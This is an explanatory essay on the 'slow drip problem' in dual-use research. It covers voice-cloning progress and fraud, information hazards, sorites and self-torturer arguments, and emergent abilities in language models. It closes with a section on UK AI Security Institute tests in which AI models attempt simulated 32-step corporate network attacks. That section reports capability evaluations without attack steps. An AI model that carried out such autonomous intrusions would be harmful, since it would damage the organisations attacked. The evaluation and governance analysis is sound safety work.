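# The slow drip problem in dual-use research: why gradual advances make dangerous work hard to separate from safe work

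## What is the slow drip problem, and where does the idea come from?

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for good or harm. The slow drip problem is the difficulty of separating dangerous research from safe research when a dual-use field advances in steps so small that no single step appears to make the difference. Aviv Ovadya, founder of the Thoughtful Technology Project, and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, named the problem in 2019 while writing about how researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) should publish work that others might abuse.

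In export law, "dual use" has an older meaning that covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Biologists and ethicists now mostly use the term for research that promises large benefits and carries large risks. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, separate these two senses and warn against a looser one that includes anything that could serve a bad purpose, such as a kitchen knife. As one remedy, they consider requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

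The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, uses a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern". *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* reproduces the board's definition, which covers life-sciences research if one can reasonably anticipate that its results could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Whether research fits this category depends mostly on how one reads "reasonably", "directly" and "significant", which are all matters of degree.

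The main reason to restrict research, or its publication, is that knowledge is hard to take back. Nobody can recall a method that thousands of people have read, the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty product. The harmful method is also often the same as the useful one. In the foreword to the World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), Soumya Swaminathan, then the organization's chief scientist, points out that advances in synthetic biology could yield new medicines and could also make ordinary organisms more dangerous.

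But openness has considerable value, because scientists check one another's work by reading it and build on what they read. In *Dual dual-use research of concern*, Satyanarayana (2011) quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's view that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is". Restriction can also leave control of a technology with a few wealthy laboratories and keep defenders as ignorant as attackers. For example, people who build detectors for fake voices need to know how the fakes work.

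### The 2019 paper and its four problems

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) wrote *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* in response to rapid improvements in synthetic media, meaning generated or manipulated audio, video, images and text. Criminals were already using synthetic voices for financial fraud, and other people were using face-swapping tools to harass journalists. Earlier that year, the AI company OpenAI had held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The decision split the field, as Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) recount in a follow-up paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*.

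Their first paper lists four obstacles to reducing harm by limiting access to research: the slow drip problem, the composition problem, the conflation problem and the defector problem. The slow drip problem is that research, they write, "can be a slow and continuous evolution", which makes it hard to say where safe work ends and dangerous work begins. The four problems overlap in practice, but they can be distinguished using the example of voice cloning, the technology for making a computer speak in a particular person's voice.

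Composition means combining harmless parts into something that can do harm. For example, banks use speaker verification to check a caller's identity, and text-to-speech software reads text aloud. A researcher in either field could truthfully say that their work imitates nobody. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) describes systems that transfer knowledge from a speaker-verification network to text-to-speech software, so that the software more closely imitates people whose voices were not in its training data. Composition doesn't require gradual progress, because one person could combine two finished technologies.

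The conflation problem would remain even if a single paper had introduced voice cloning in finished form. It arises because the capability the field legitimately pursues is the same one that can be misused. A translator and a fraudster both want a synthetic voice that listeners mistake for the original speaker. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of convincing machine dialogue, which can support people or manipulate them in large numbers.

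The defector problem is a failure of cooperation, which even a perfectly sharp line between safe and dangerous work would not solve. Suppose everyone agreed on where the dangerous part of voice cloning began, and every laboratory except one stayed behind that line. The remaining laboratory could publish or sell the forbidden system and profit from the others' restraint.

The slow drip problem can arise without defectors or unexpected combinations, and even when everyone agrees that a flat, robotic voice deceives nobody and a perfect copy of a chief executive's voice is dangerous. The trouble lies in the gradual advances between those two extremes. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces these advances from early systems that stitched together recorded fragments of speech, through the statistical models of the 1990s, to Google's WaveNet in 2016,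 a neural network that generated natural-sounding speech. By 2023, VALL-E could copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech.

Many smaller steps came between these landmarks, and each had an ordinary engineering purpose. Tacotron 2 sounded better than Tacotron partly because its developers replaced the component that turns acoustic features into sound. FastSpeech generated speech faster. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (August 2026) shows how small the step can now be, since one extra layer lets an existing audio-and-video generator clone voices. In its tests, the likeness improved as the sample of real speech lengthened to about four seconds, then levelled off.

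It is hard to name a paper in this series that someone should have held back. Sun and colleagues call some of the systems breakthroughs, and WaveNet was arguably a visible step. But WaveNet improved natural speech generally, so holding it back would have blocked voices for accessibility tools and virtual assistants as well as fakes. The first harm doesn't show where to draw the line either. Sun and colleagues report that in 2019 a British energy company transferred $243,000 after a cloned voice impersonated the chief executive of its parent company. This was four years before VALL-E, so a rule that applied only once a few seconds of audio were enough to clone a voice would have come too late for that company.

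Despite its name, the slow drip problem can arise in a fast-moving field. Getting from WaveNet to VALL-E took seven years, which is quick by the standards of most sciences. The line between safe and dangerous work is hard to draw because each advance is small compared with the total progress.

### Kinds of hazard, and the access ratchet

The danger of an advance also depends on the form in which researchers release it. Ovadya and Whittlestone draw "loosely" on earlier work in philosophy for this part of their argument. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished six ways in which information can carry such a risk, including through specific data, general ideas and simply drawing attention to something. He aimed to catalogue these hazards and expressly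 did not compare their harms with the benefits of knowledge.

Ovadya and Whittlestone keep the data and attention hazards from Bostrom's table and add the product hazard. A product hazard is finished software that a person can use directly for harm, such as a free voice-cloning program. It matters most when the potential misuser has little technical skill, or a motive so weak that any effort would put them off.

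A data hazard consists of detailed information or outputs. In voice cloning, these would be the trained model, the code or the training recordings, which help people who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers. An attention hazard can arise without any new material. For example, a news story about how well cloned voices work in telephone fraud may give the idea to a fraudster who had not thought of it.

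The 2019 paper drops Bostrom's separate category of idea hazards and folds part of it into attention hazards. This loses Bostrom's observation that merely showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to achieve it. If a laboratory played one convincing clone to an audience but published neither paper nor code, its rivals would still learn that the goal was within reach.

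A measure against one kind of hazard can make another worse. Researchers who keep quiet about voice fraud reduce the attention hazard, but telephone companies may do nothing about callers who fake their numbers until the public is worried. In that case, the researchers' silence leaves the product hazard in place. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the secret is valuable.

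Ovadya and Whittlestone place three stages between a published capability and actual harm. First, malicious people must become aware of the capability and believe that it would help them. Second, they must be able to deploy it, which depends on the expertise they can hire, how easily they can reproduce the work from what is public, and whether it fits into what they already do. For example, telephone fraud was established before voice cloning, so a cloned voice fits in easily. Third, the returns must be good enough for them to keep using it.

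Movement along this path goes mostly one way, because once people have easy access to a technology, nobody can generally withdraw it. The authors call this the access ratchet. They use it to argue against the common defence that a capability must be harmless because nobody has abused it yet. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in a video as it plays, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easily usable product. The lack of abuse in that time was therefore little evidence of what would happen once such a product existed. Easily usable products already existed for still images, in the form of websites that generate realistic faces for anyone.

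The ratchet makes the slow drip problem serious. If access were reversible, a field could wait until harm appeared and then pull back. Because it is not, a community that realises only afterwards that it has gone too far has few remedies left, though it can still slow the next stage. In an article about the paper for *MIT Technology Review*, Ovadya conceded that in many cases such efforts may gain only a little more time, which others would have to use to build defences.

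### Three decisions

People who argue about dangerous research often treat three decisions as one: whether to do the work, whether to publish it, and whether to release a system that others can use. Gradual progress makes each decision hard for different reasons.

In machine learning, the hardest question to settle is whether to do the work, because researchers tend to build general capabilities that serve many purposes. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk before a project begins, as institutional review boards do for studies on human subjects. This might threaten openness less than suppressing finished results. But such a board would receive proposals for small advances, such as slightly more natural intonation or slightly shorter voice samples. Each would bring a definite benefit and add almost imperceptibly to the risk, so the board would have little reason to refuse any of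 them. Many proposals would never reach the board, and WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) lists as one of the main obstacles that researchers may not recognise the dual-use potential of their own work.

Individual scientists choose what to submit, universities regulate what their members do, and publishers make the final decision on what is published, according to *The dual use of research ethics committees*. An editor usually judges one manuscript at a time, comparing it with published work that already contains nearly everything in it. WHO notes that there is no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. Journals' own checks are voluntary and uneven. Participants at a September 2025 WHO meeting of publishers and editors discussed their differing definitions of dual-use research and the other routes by which authors can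 publish, according to the meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*.

Releasing a usable system is a separate decision from publishing the research, since a laboratory can describe its work in a paper and withhold the code, as the Face2Face researchers did. The 2019 paper also lists a range of intermediate options. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made its users speak particular phrases so that they could not simply feed in recordings of somebody else. Such decisions change who can use a capability even when the capability has hardly changed, so a workable line may still exist for products even if none can be drawn for research.

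### A name that few people use

Ovadya and Whittlestone named the slow drip problem but did not analyse it. They give it one sentence in a list of four problems and do not return to it in their recommendations. They do not explain why gradual advances should make it hard to draw a line between safe and dangerous work, or ask whether danger rises at the same pace as capability. They say only that careful release might reduce harm, without solving any of the four problems, if it slows the spread of harmful uses. Their follow-up paper a few months later covers much of the same material but does not mention the term.

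The label has not caught on since, but the difficulty it describes is familiar. In biology, it appears as a complaint about definitions. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the concept of dual use had failed in its purpose of identifying research that needs extra scrutiny. In AI, much of the discussion takes place under the heading of "publication norms". Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* looks to older fields for guidance but warns that they have not entirely solved the problem either.

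*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a closely related problem, which it calls a specification problem. Interviewees raised it when discussing red lines, thresholds at which developers or governments would have to respond drastically. A vague threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement" is close to what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it, while a score on a particular test is easy to measure but may have little to do with that fear. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

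## Why do many small steps make a line hard to draw?

The slow drip problem has the same structure as the sorites paradox, a puzzle from the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains makes a heap. If we replace the grains with published advances and "heap" with "dangerous", the same reasoning implies that no advance is ever dangerous.

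### The argument step by step

Take an invented series of ten papers on voice cloning. The researchers play cloned voices over the telephone to people who know the real speaker, and count how many of them mistake the clone for that person. The system in paper 1 fools 5% of listeners and the system in paper 2 fools 15%. Each later paper adds ten percentage points, until the system in paper 10 fools 95%. The argument then runs as follows:

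1. Paper 1 is safe to publish.
2. If paper 1 is safe, so is paper 2. If paper 2 is safe, so is paper 3. The same holds for each neighbouring pair, up to papers 9 and 10.
3. Therefore, paper 10 is safe to publish.

The middle line contains nine premises. Each sounds reasonable, because it is odd to call one paper harmless and the next dangerous when they differ so little. If ten percentage points seems like a large difference, we can insert nine more papers into each gap, which gives 91 papers, each improving on the last by one point. The premises are then even harder to deny, and the conclusion is the same.

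The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. There must be an ordered series, neighbouring members must differ only slightly, and a word must be true of the first member and false of the last. Philosophers use "tolerance" for the apparent rule that if a vague word applies to one member of such a series, it also applies to its neighbour.

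The argument works equally well in reverse. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) starts from a million grains and reaches the absurd result that a single grain is a heap. In the voice-cloning series, the reverse argument is that paper 10 is dangerous and making a system slightly less convincing does not make it safe, so paper 1 is dangerous too. Someone who uses the upward version to defend publishing everything cannot rebut an opponent who uses the downward version to argue for banning everything.

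In an informal version, the "forced march", a person has to classify the members of the series one at a time, as journal editors do when they judge manuscripts individually.

### Where the argument goes wrong

Nearly all philosophers agree that the conclusion is false, but they disagree about what is wrong with the premises.

Supporters of the epistemic theory say that one of the nine conditional premises is false. They believe that "safe" has a sharp boundary, perhaps between papers 5 and 6, which nobody can discover. Timothy Williamson, one of the theory's main defenders, argues that the boundary depends on how people use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. We can know that a paper is safe only if slightly more advanced papers are also safe, so we cannot know that the last safe paper is safe. The theory preserves ordinary logic, but even its supporters admit that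 it is hard to believe.

Supervaluationists reject the claim that every safe paper has a safe successor, without calling any one of the nine conditionals false. Suppose competent speakers could reasonably draw the line for "safe" after paper 4, 5 or 6. Wherever they draw it, there is a last safe paper, so on this view it is true that one exists. But no particular paper is the last safe one in all three cases. Critics find it strange that "there is a last safe paper" could be true when it isn't true of any particular paper that it is the last safe one.

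On degree theories, a statement can be partly true, and each conditional is slightly less than completely true. Suppose that "this paper is safe" has a truth value of 1 for paper 1 and 0 for paper 10, and falls by one ninth at each step. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, which many degree theorists use, a conditional falls short of complete truth by the drop in truth from its first part to its second, so each of the nine conditionals is eight-ninths true. Accepting any one of them introduces an error of only one ninth, but nine such errors add up to a completely false conclusion. The difficulty with this theory is justifying the numbers.

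Contextualists think the standard shifts as people move along the series. Hans Kamp held that each conditional is true when someone considers that pair of cases, although the general claim is false. Diana Raffman added that when people on a forced march switch from one word to the other, they also reclassify some of the cases they just passed. If this applies to research, researchers who first object to paper 7 will probably decide that papers 5 and 6 were dangerous too, but by then thousands of people will have read them.

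Raffman later argued that a vague word has several permissible stopping places. Going down through the ages of ballerinas from 60 to 20, one competent speaker may stop using "old" at 33 and another at 32. Each choice is arbitrary, and neither is a mistake. On this account, the general premise is false because every competent speaker stops somewhere.

An editor does not need to know which theory is right, because under any of them the editor can reject the conclusion about paper 10 without being able to name the paper where the danger began.

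### Vague words, unknown facts and conflicting values

A committee that cannot decide whether paper 5 is dangerous may be unsure what "dangerous" means, unsure of the facts, or divided over values. Each problem needs a different remedy.

If the members know how many listeners the system fools and how many frauds it will cause, and still hesitate to call it dangerous, their problem is vagueness. The entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone cuts one head off a two-headed man. No investigation could settle whether the man has been decapitated, because we already have all the relevant facts. It helps if someone with authority stipulates what the vague word will mean for a particular purpose, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood. The drawback, as the interviewee on red lines pointed out, is that the precise definition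 may drift away from what people feared.

A separate difficulty is that the committee may not know whether criminals would find the system easier to use than their existing methods, or whether banks could detect it. Tests, fraud statistics and interviews with investigators would help, though some of the evidence will appear only after publication. The nine conditionals also rest on the factual assumption that a small gain in capability brings only a small gain in danger. If fraud became profitable only once a system fooled 60% of listeners, the step from 55% to 65% would matter far more than the others.

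People can also agree on the facts and the meaning of "dangerous" and still disagree about what to do. Suppose publishing paper 5 would lead to 1,000 more frauds and give natural-sounding replacement voices to 5,000 patients who have lost their own. One member may think this is worth it and another may not. More measurement will not settle their disagreement, so they need either a fair way to decide, such as a vote or a ruling by an accountable body, or a change to the project that protects possible victims without depriving the patients.

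The committee can find out why it is stuck by imagining that every possible measurement has been made. If its members would then agree, they were missing facts. If they would all hold the paper back but still argue over whether to call it "dangerous", they disagree only about the word. If they would still make different decisions, they disagree about values.

Often all three are present, partly because danger has several dimensions. The encyclopedia's entry on the sorites notes that two patches of colour can differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so neither is clearly redder. Similarly, one cloning system may be more convincing while another needs a shorter recording. People who weigh these features differently will disagree about which system is more dangerous, and therefore about the order of the series.

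### The self-torturer

Even if people agreed on what "dangerous" means, some of the difficulty would remain, because each step can still look worth taking. The philosopher Warren Quinn described this problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). In the version in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012), a woman wears a device that passes electric current through her body. At each stage she can turn its dial up one setting and receive $100,000. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, and she can never turn the dial back down.

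Taking the money seems sensible every time. But if she always takes it, she ends up in unbearable pain and would gladly return it all to go back to zero. She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on, yet prefers setting 0 to the last one. Her preferences are circular, which standard theories of rational choice forbid. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) reproduces a passage in which he mentions one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette and one more moment of idleness.

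A research field resembles the self-torturer because each small step looks worthwhile and nobody can reverse it. One response is to deny that the steps are harmless. Suppose the nine steps from paper 1 to paper 10 bring total benefits worth 90 and total harms worth 180 on some common scale. The average step then brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 20, so at least one step must do more harm than good. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post criticising Tenenbaum and Raffman, takes a similar view of pain. It describes our interest in avoiding pain as graded rather than vague, which would mean that every small increase in pain matters at least a little.

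Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy give a reason to think the woman's imperceptible steps really increase her pain. If she tried the settings many times in random order, she might describe one as "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one up 4% of the time. This would be evidence that the higher setting hurts more, so she should reach a point where the money no longer makes up for the expected pain.

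Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, and that how she would describe the settings at other times doesn't create a felt difference between them. They also think it would be odd for her to refuse $100,000 for one isolated turn of the dial. This reply is weaker for research than for private pain. If a million people answer criminals' calls, a system that fools one percentage point more of them will deceive 10,000 more people. A regulator has to count those victims even though no individual could notice the improvement.

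The averaging argument helps less when every step carries the same small chance of disaster. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider a smoker for whom each cigarette has an equal, independent chance of causing cancer. Because every choice is the same as the one before, standard theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. They find it implausible that someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then stops must be irrational. In research, if each of 100 releases had an independent 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Since every release would carry the same risk, none would stand out as the place to stop.

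### Stopping at a point that is not uniquely right

Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article won't stop an author from finishing the book, but always reading one more will. Since no single moment of writing is necessary, the author is rationally required only to write enough over the whole period, not to write at any particular moment. The author may also rationally put the newspaper down at a given moment, even though one more article would have been more enjoyable and done no harm.

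In the same way, the self-torturer must end up with an acceptable combination of money and pain. She may stop at setting 25 or 26, and neither needs to be the best. If she continues to the last setting, her conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single turn of the dial was. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept this consequence and call it "top-down irrationality".

They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets every previous turn and doesn't expect another offer. He seems reasonable each time he takes the money, even though he ends in agony. An editor who judges each manuscript without considering the series is in much the same position. Editors who know that more papers are coming have a reason to stop that they wouldn't have for a single paper.

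Other philosophers doubt that this solves the puzzle. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that vague projects give no reason to revise standard theory if they are merely further instances of the sorites. He thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails for most such projects and for the self-torturer. Michael Bratman proposes that the woman decide in advance where to stop. If she chooses 25, she should keep to that decision, because once she abandons it she has little reason to expect that she will keep to another. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that 26 would also be acceptable, and that a rational person could simply stop there. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both kinds of answer incomplete.

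Tenenbaum and Raffman's objection to Bratman is fairly convincing for a single person in full control of the dial. In a research field, however, many laboratories make their own decisions, and one that goes a step past an agreed limit can't promise that its competitors will stop at the next one. Bratman's fear of sliding to the bottom is therefore more realistic for a field than for an individual.

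### Clear cases without a clear boundary

The distinction between safe and dangerous research is real even if no exact line separates the two, although some people conclude from the sorites paradox that it is an illusion. Varzi (2003) points out in *Vagueness* that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler took the extreme view of ordinary vague words and held that nothing is a heap and nobody is bald. If we treated "dangerous" the same way, we would have to call a perfect imitation of a chief executive harmless merely because it came at the end of a long series of small steps.

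Vague words are useful even without exact boundaries, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes recent work on how they convey information. An editor can still use the word "dangerous" to justify treating paper 10 differently from paper 1. Some places to draw the line are also better than others. If papers 1 to 3 are clearly safe and papers 8 to 10 clearly dangerous, a line after paper 5 is defensible, but a line after paper 9 is not, because it would put two clearly dangerous papers on the safe side.

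Adding a middle category for work that needs further review can be useful, but it replaces one blurred boundary with two, since nobody can say exactly where that category begins or ends. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

### Why an arbitrary line can still be worth having

A speed limit of 50 is arbitrary, because 49 or 51 would work about as well. But drivers and police need to use the same number, and sharing one matters more than letting each driver choose a slightly better one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people settle on shared choices like this, which he called focal points. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too.

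Schelling argued that focal points also help opponents to limit a conflict. "No poison gas" is an easier rule to keep than "some poison gas", because once any amount is permitted, people can argue for slightly more. For the same reason, a rule against cloning anyone's voice without consent is easier to keep than a rule against systems that fool more than 47% of listeners. A number can also become a focal point if people agree on it early and publicly, as embryologists did with a limit of 14 days.

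In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as a situation in which a decision you might like makes it more likely that others will later take one you oppose. He thinks we should ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw a line between the two decisions, rather than whether we can. One mechanism he describes is that busy people reasonably ignore small changes, which then add up.

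*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a later article on the same subject, adds that decisions in law, ethics and public policy usually need a justification. In research, a justification for one decision can be reused for later ones. If a board approves paper 6 because it goes only slightly beyond paper 5, the same argument can be made for paper 7. A fixed line gives the board a reason to refuse that does not depend on how far each paper goes beyond the one before.

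A firm line can also make people more willing to allow the work below it. Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people block a good measure because they fear what will follow. He suggests that constitutional rights can reduce this fear, since voters may accept a small restriction on a right more readily if the courts will prevent a large one. Similarly, a committee that trusts a limit after paper 5 can approve papers 1 to 5 without worrying about paper 10. A credible limit makes the first measure less likely to lead to the later one, which is one of the three factors in Volokh's account of the decision, along with how much you like the first measure and how much you dislike the later one.

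Simple rules are also easier to apply. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy drawn from Volokh's article, notes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test seemed so hard to administer. A review board could abandon a detailed, case-by-case standard for similar reasons.

A simple rule will misclassify some papers. When it is uncertain whether a paper is dangerous, we can estimate how cautious the line should be. Let *p* be the probability that a paper is dangerous, *H* the loss from publishing a dangerous paper, and *B* the loss from holding back a harmless one. Holding the paper back is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If publishing a dangerous paper is nine times as bad as holding back a harmless one, the board should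 hold back any paper with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

Most of the papers such a board holds back near the line will therefore be harmless. This may be the right policy when publication is irreversible and a withheld paper can still appear later. But some researchers will lose credit for their work, and some patients will wait longer for a voice. A more permissive line would spare them but lead to more fraud victims.

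Researchers may also adapt to the line, for example by tuning a system to score just below it or by splitting one large advance across several papers. The board can correct some mistakes by granting exceptions, but the next applicant can then argue that their paper differs only slightly from the one just exempted.

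## Does danger grow as smoothly as capability?

The argument that no paper on voice cloning is ever dangerous depends on the assumption that a small gain in capability adds only a little danger. Tests of language models and the people who use them suggest that this assumption is often wrong, because danger can rise sharply with a small gain in capability and can also stay low as test scores improve.

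### Sudden abilities in language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as developers train larger models with more computing power. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which performance on particular tasks did not improve as smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

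OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better. On another test, Word in Context, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause, but Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later scored above chance without the redesign they had suggested.

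*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that such jumps might be a "mirage" caused by how models are scored. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model must get *n* tokens right and gets each one right with probability *x*, its score is roughly *x* to the power *n*. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that a few widely spaced points on such a curve look like a leap even though *x* rose steadily.

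Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found the loss was already improving at model sizes where the usual scores were still near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete because they had also seen jumps in classification tests, which don't require a long answer.

A smooth score can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives an example using the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the same option averages 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model does better than chance at picking the right answer. The sudden improvements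 remained on a measure of whether models could tell right answers from wrong ones, and they came once the loss had fallen to a certain level.

Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random starting point. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups on a long-addition task, those that had learned the general method and those that had failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size, as is usual, could therefore see either a sudden leap or a fairly smooth rise, depending on luck.

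Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they used a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters when they reset its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format, and others scored near zero. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

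In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined copies of models saved during training, with sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

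These models are tiny by current standards, because training hundreds of large ones would cost too much. It is unclear how often the largest models gain abilities this way, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Either way, predicting performance on particular tasks from scale is hard even with carefully constructed metrics, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes such predictions as much noisier than predictions of the loss. A developer may therefore know almost exactly how well the next model will predict text without knowing which dangerous tasks it will be able to do.

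### The arithmetic of a long task

The all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and his co-authors criticised is often the right one for assessing misuse. A fraudulent bank transfer either goes through or it doesn't, and a burglar who has to open ten locks gets nothing if he opens only nine.

If a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of completing the task is *p*³². The last column of the table gives the average number of steps completed before the first failure, counting all 32 if none fails.

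| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 3% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27 |

Raising reliability per step from 0.80 to 0.90 more than doubles the average progress but leaves only a 3% chance of completing the task. Raising it to 0.99 increases that chance to 72%. The rate of completed tasks therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though reliability per step improves steadily throughout.

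*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete, given its reliability on each step. With a 50% chance of success, a model can complete about 7 steps at a reliability of 0.90, 14 at 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The last improvement is less than one percentage point and would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can complete ten times as long.

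Real models break both assumptions behind this arithmetic. A step can be harder in a chain than on its own. *h1* (2025) describes a model trained on single school-level maths problems, which solved 86.8% of them. If the steps were independent, it would have solved about 57% of chains of four, but it solved 6.7%. Training on longer chains helped more than further training on single problems.

An error also doesn't have to end the task if the model notices it and tries again. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.80, and failed attempts do no damage. With two attempts per step, the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 0.1% to 27%, and with three it rises to 77%. The model's skill at each attempt stays the same, so the improvement comes only from having time for more attempts.

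### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can measure partial progress as well as complete success.

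Results for two models from the AI company Anthropic show how different these measures can look. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its average progress was less than 40% greater, but an attacker would have gone from no complete successes to three.

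By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a notable jump can come from a later version of the same model, without a new release. Anyone who reviews only newly named models could miss such a jump.

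The simple formula roughly fits these results. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a reliability of about 0.95 per step, which would mean complete success in about one run in five. An average of 22 steps corresponds to a reliability of nearly 0.98 and complete success in almost half of runs. The actual success rates were lower, at none in ten and three in ten, but ten runs are too few for this gap to rule out the formula.

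The assumption that every step is a single independent attempt fails more clearly on the effect of computing power. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the assumption were true, tokens beyond those needed for one pass would make no difference. In practice, a larger budget lets a model explore and correct its mistakes, as in the example with repeated attempts.

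The steps also differ in difficulty, so a modest advance can make a great difference if it removes the last serious obstacle. In Cooling Tower, the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck on a section of ordinary office IT before reaching the industrial systems that the test was meant to examine. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of completing each of 31 steps but only a 10% chance of completing the one remaining step. It would finish the whole task about 7% of the time. If its developers raised that 10% to 80% and changed nothing else, it would finish about 59% of the time.

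The tests also leave out much of what protects a real company. The simulated attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Steady trends and sudden results

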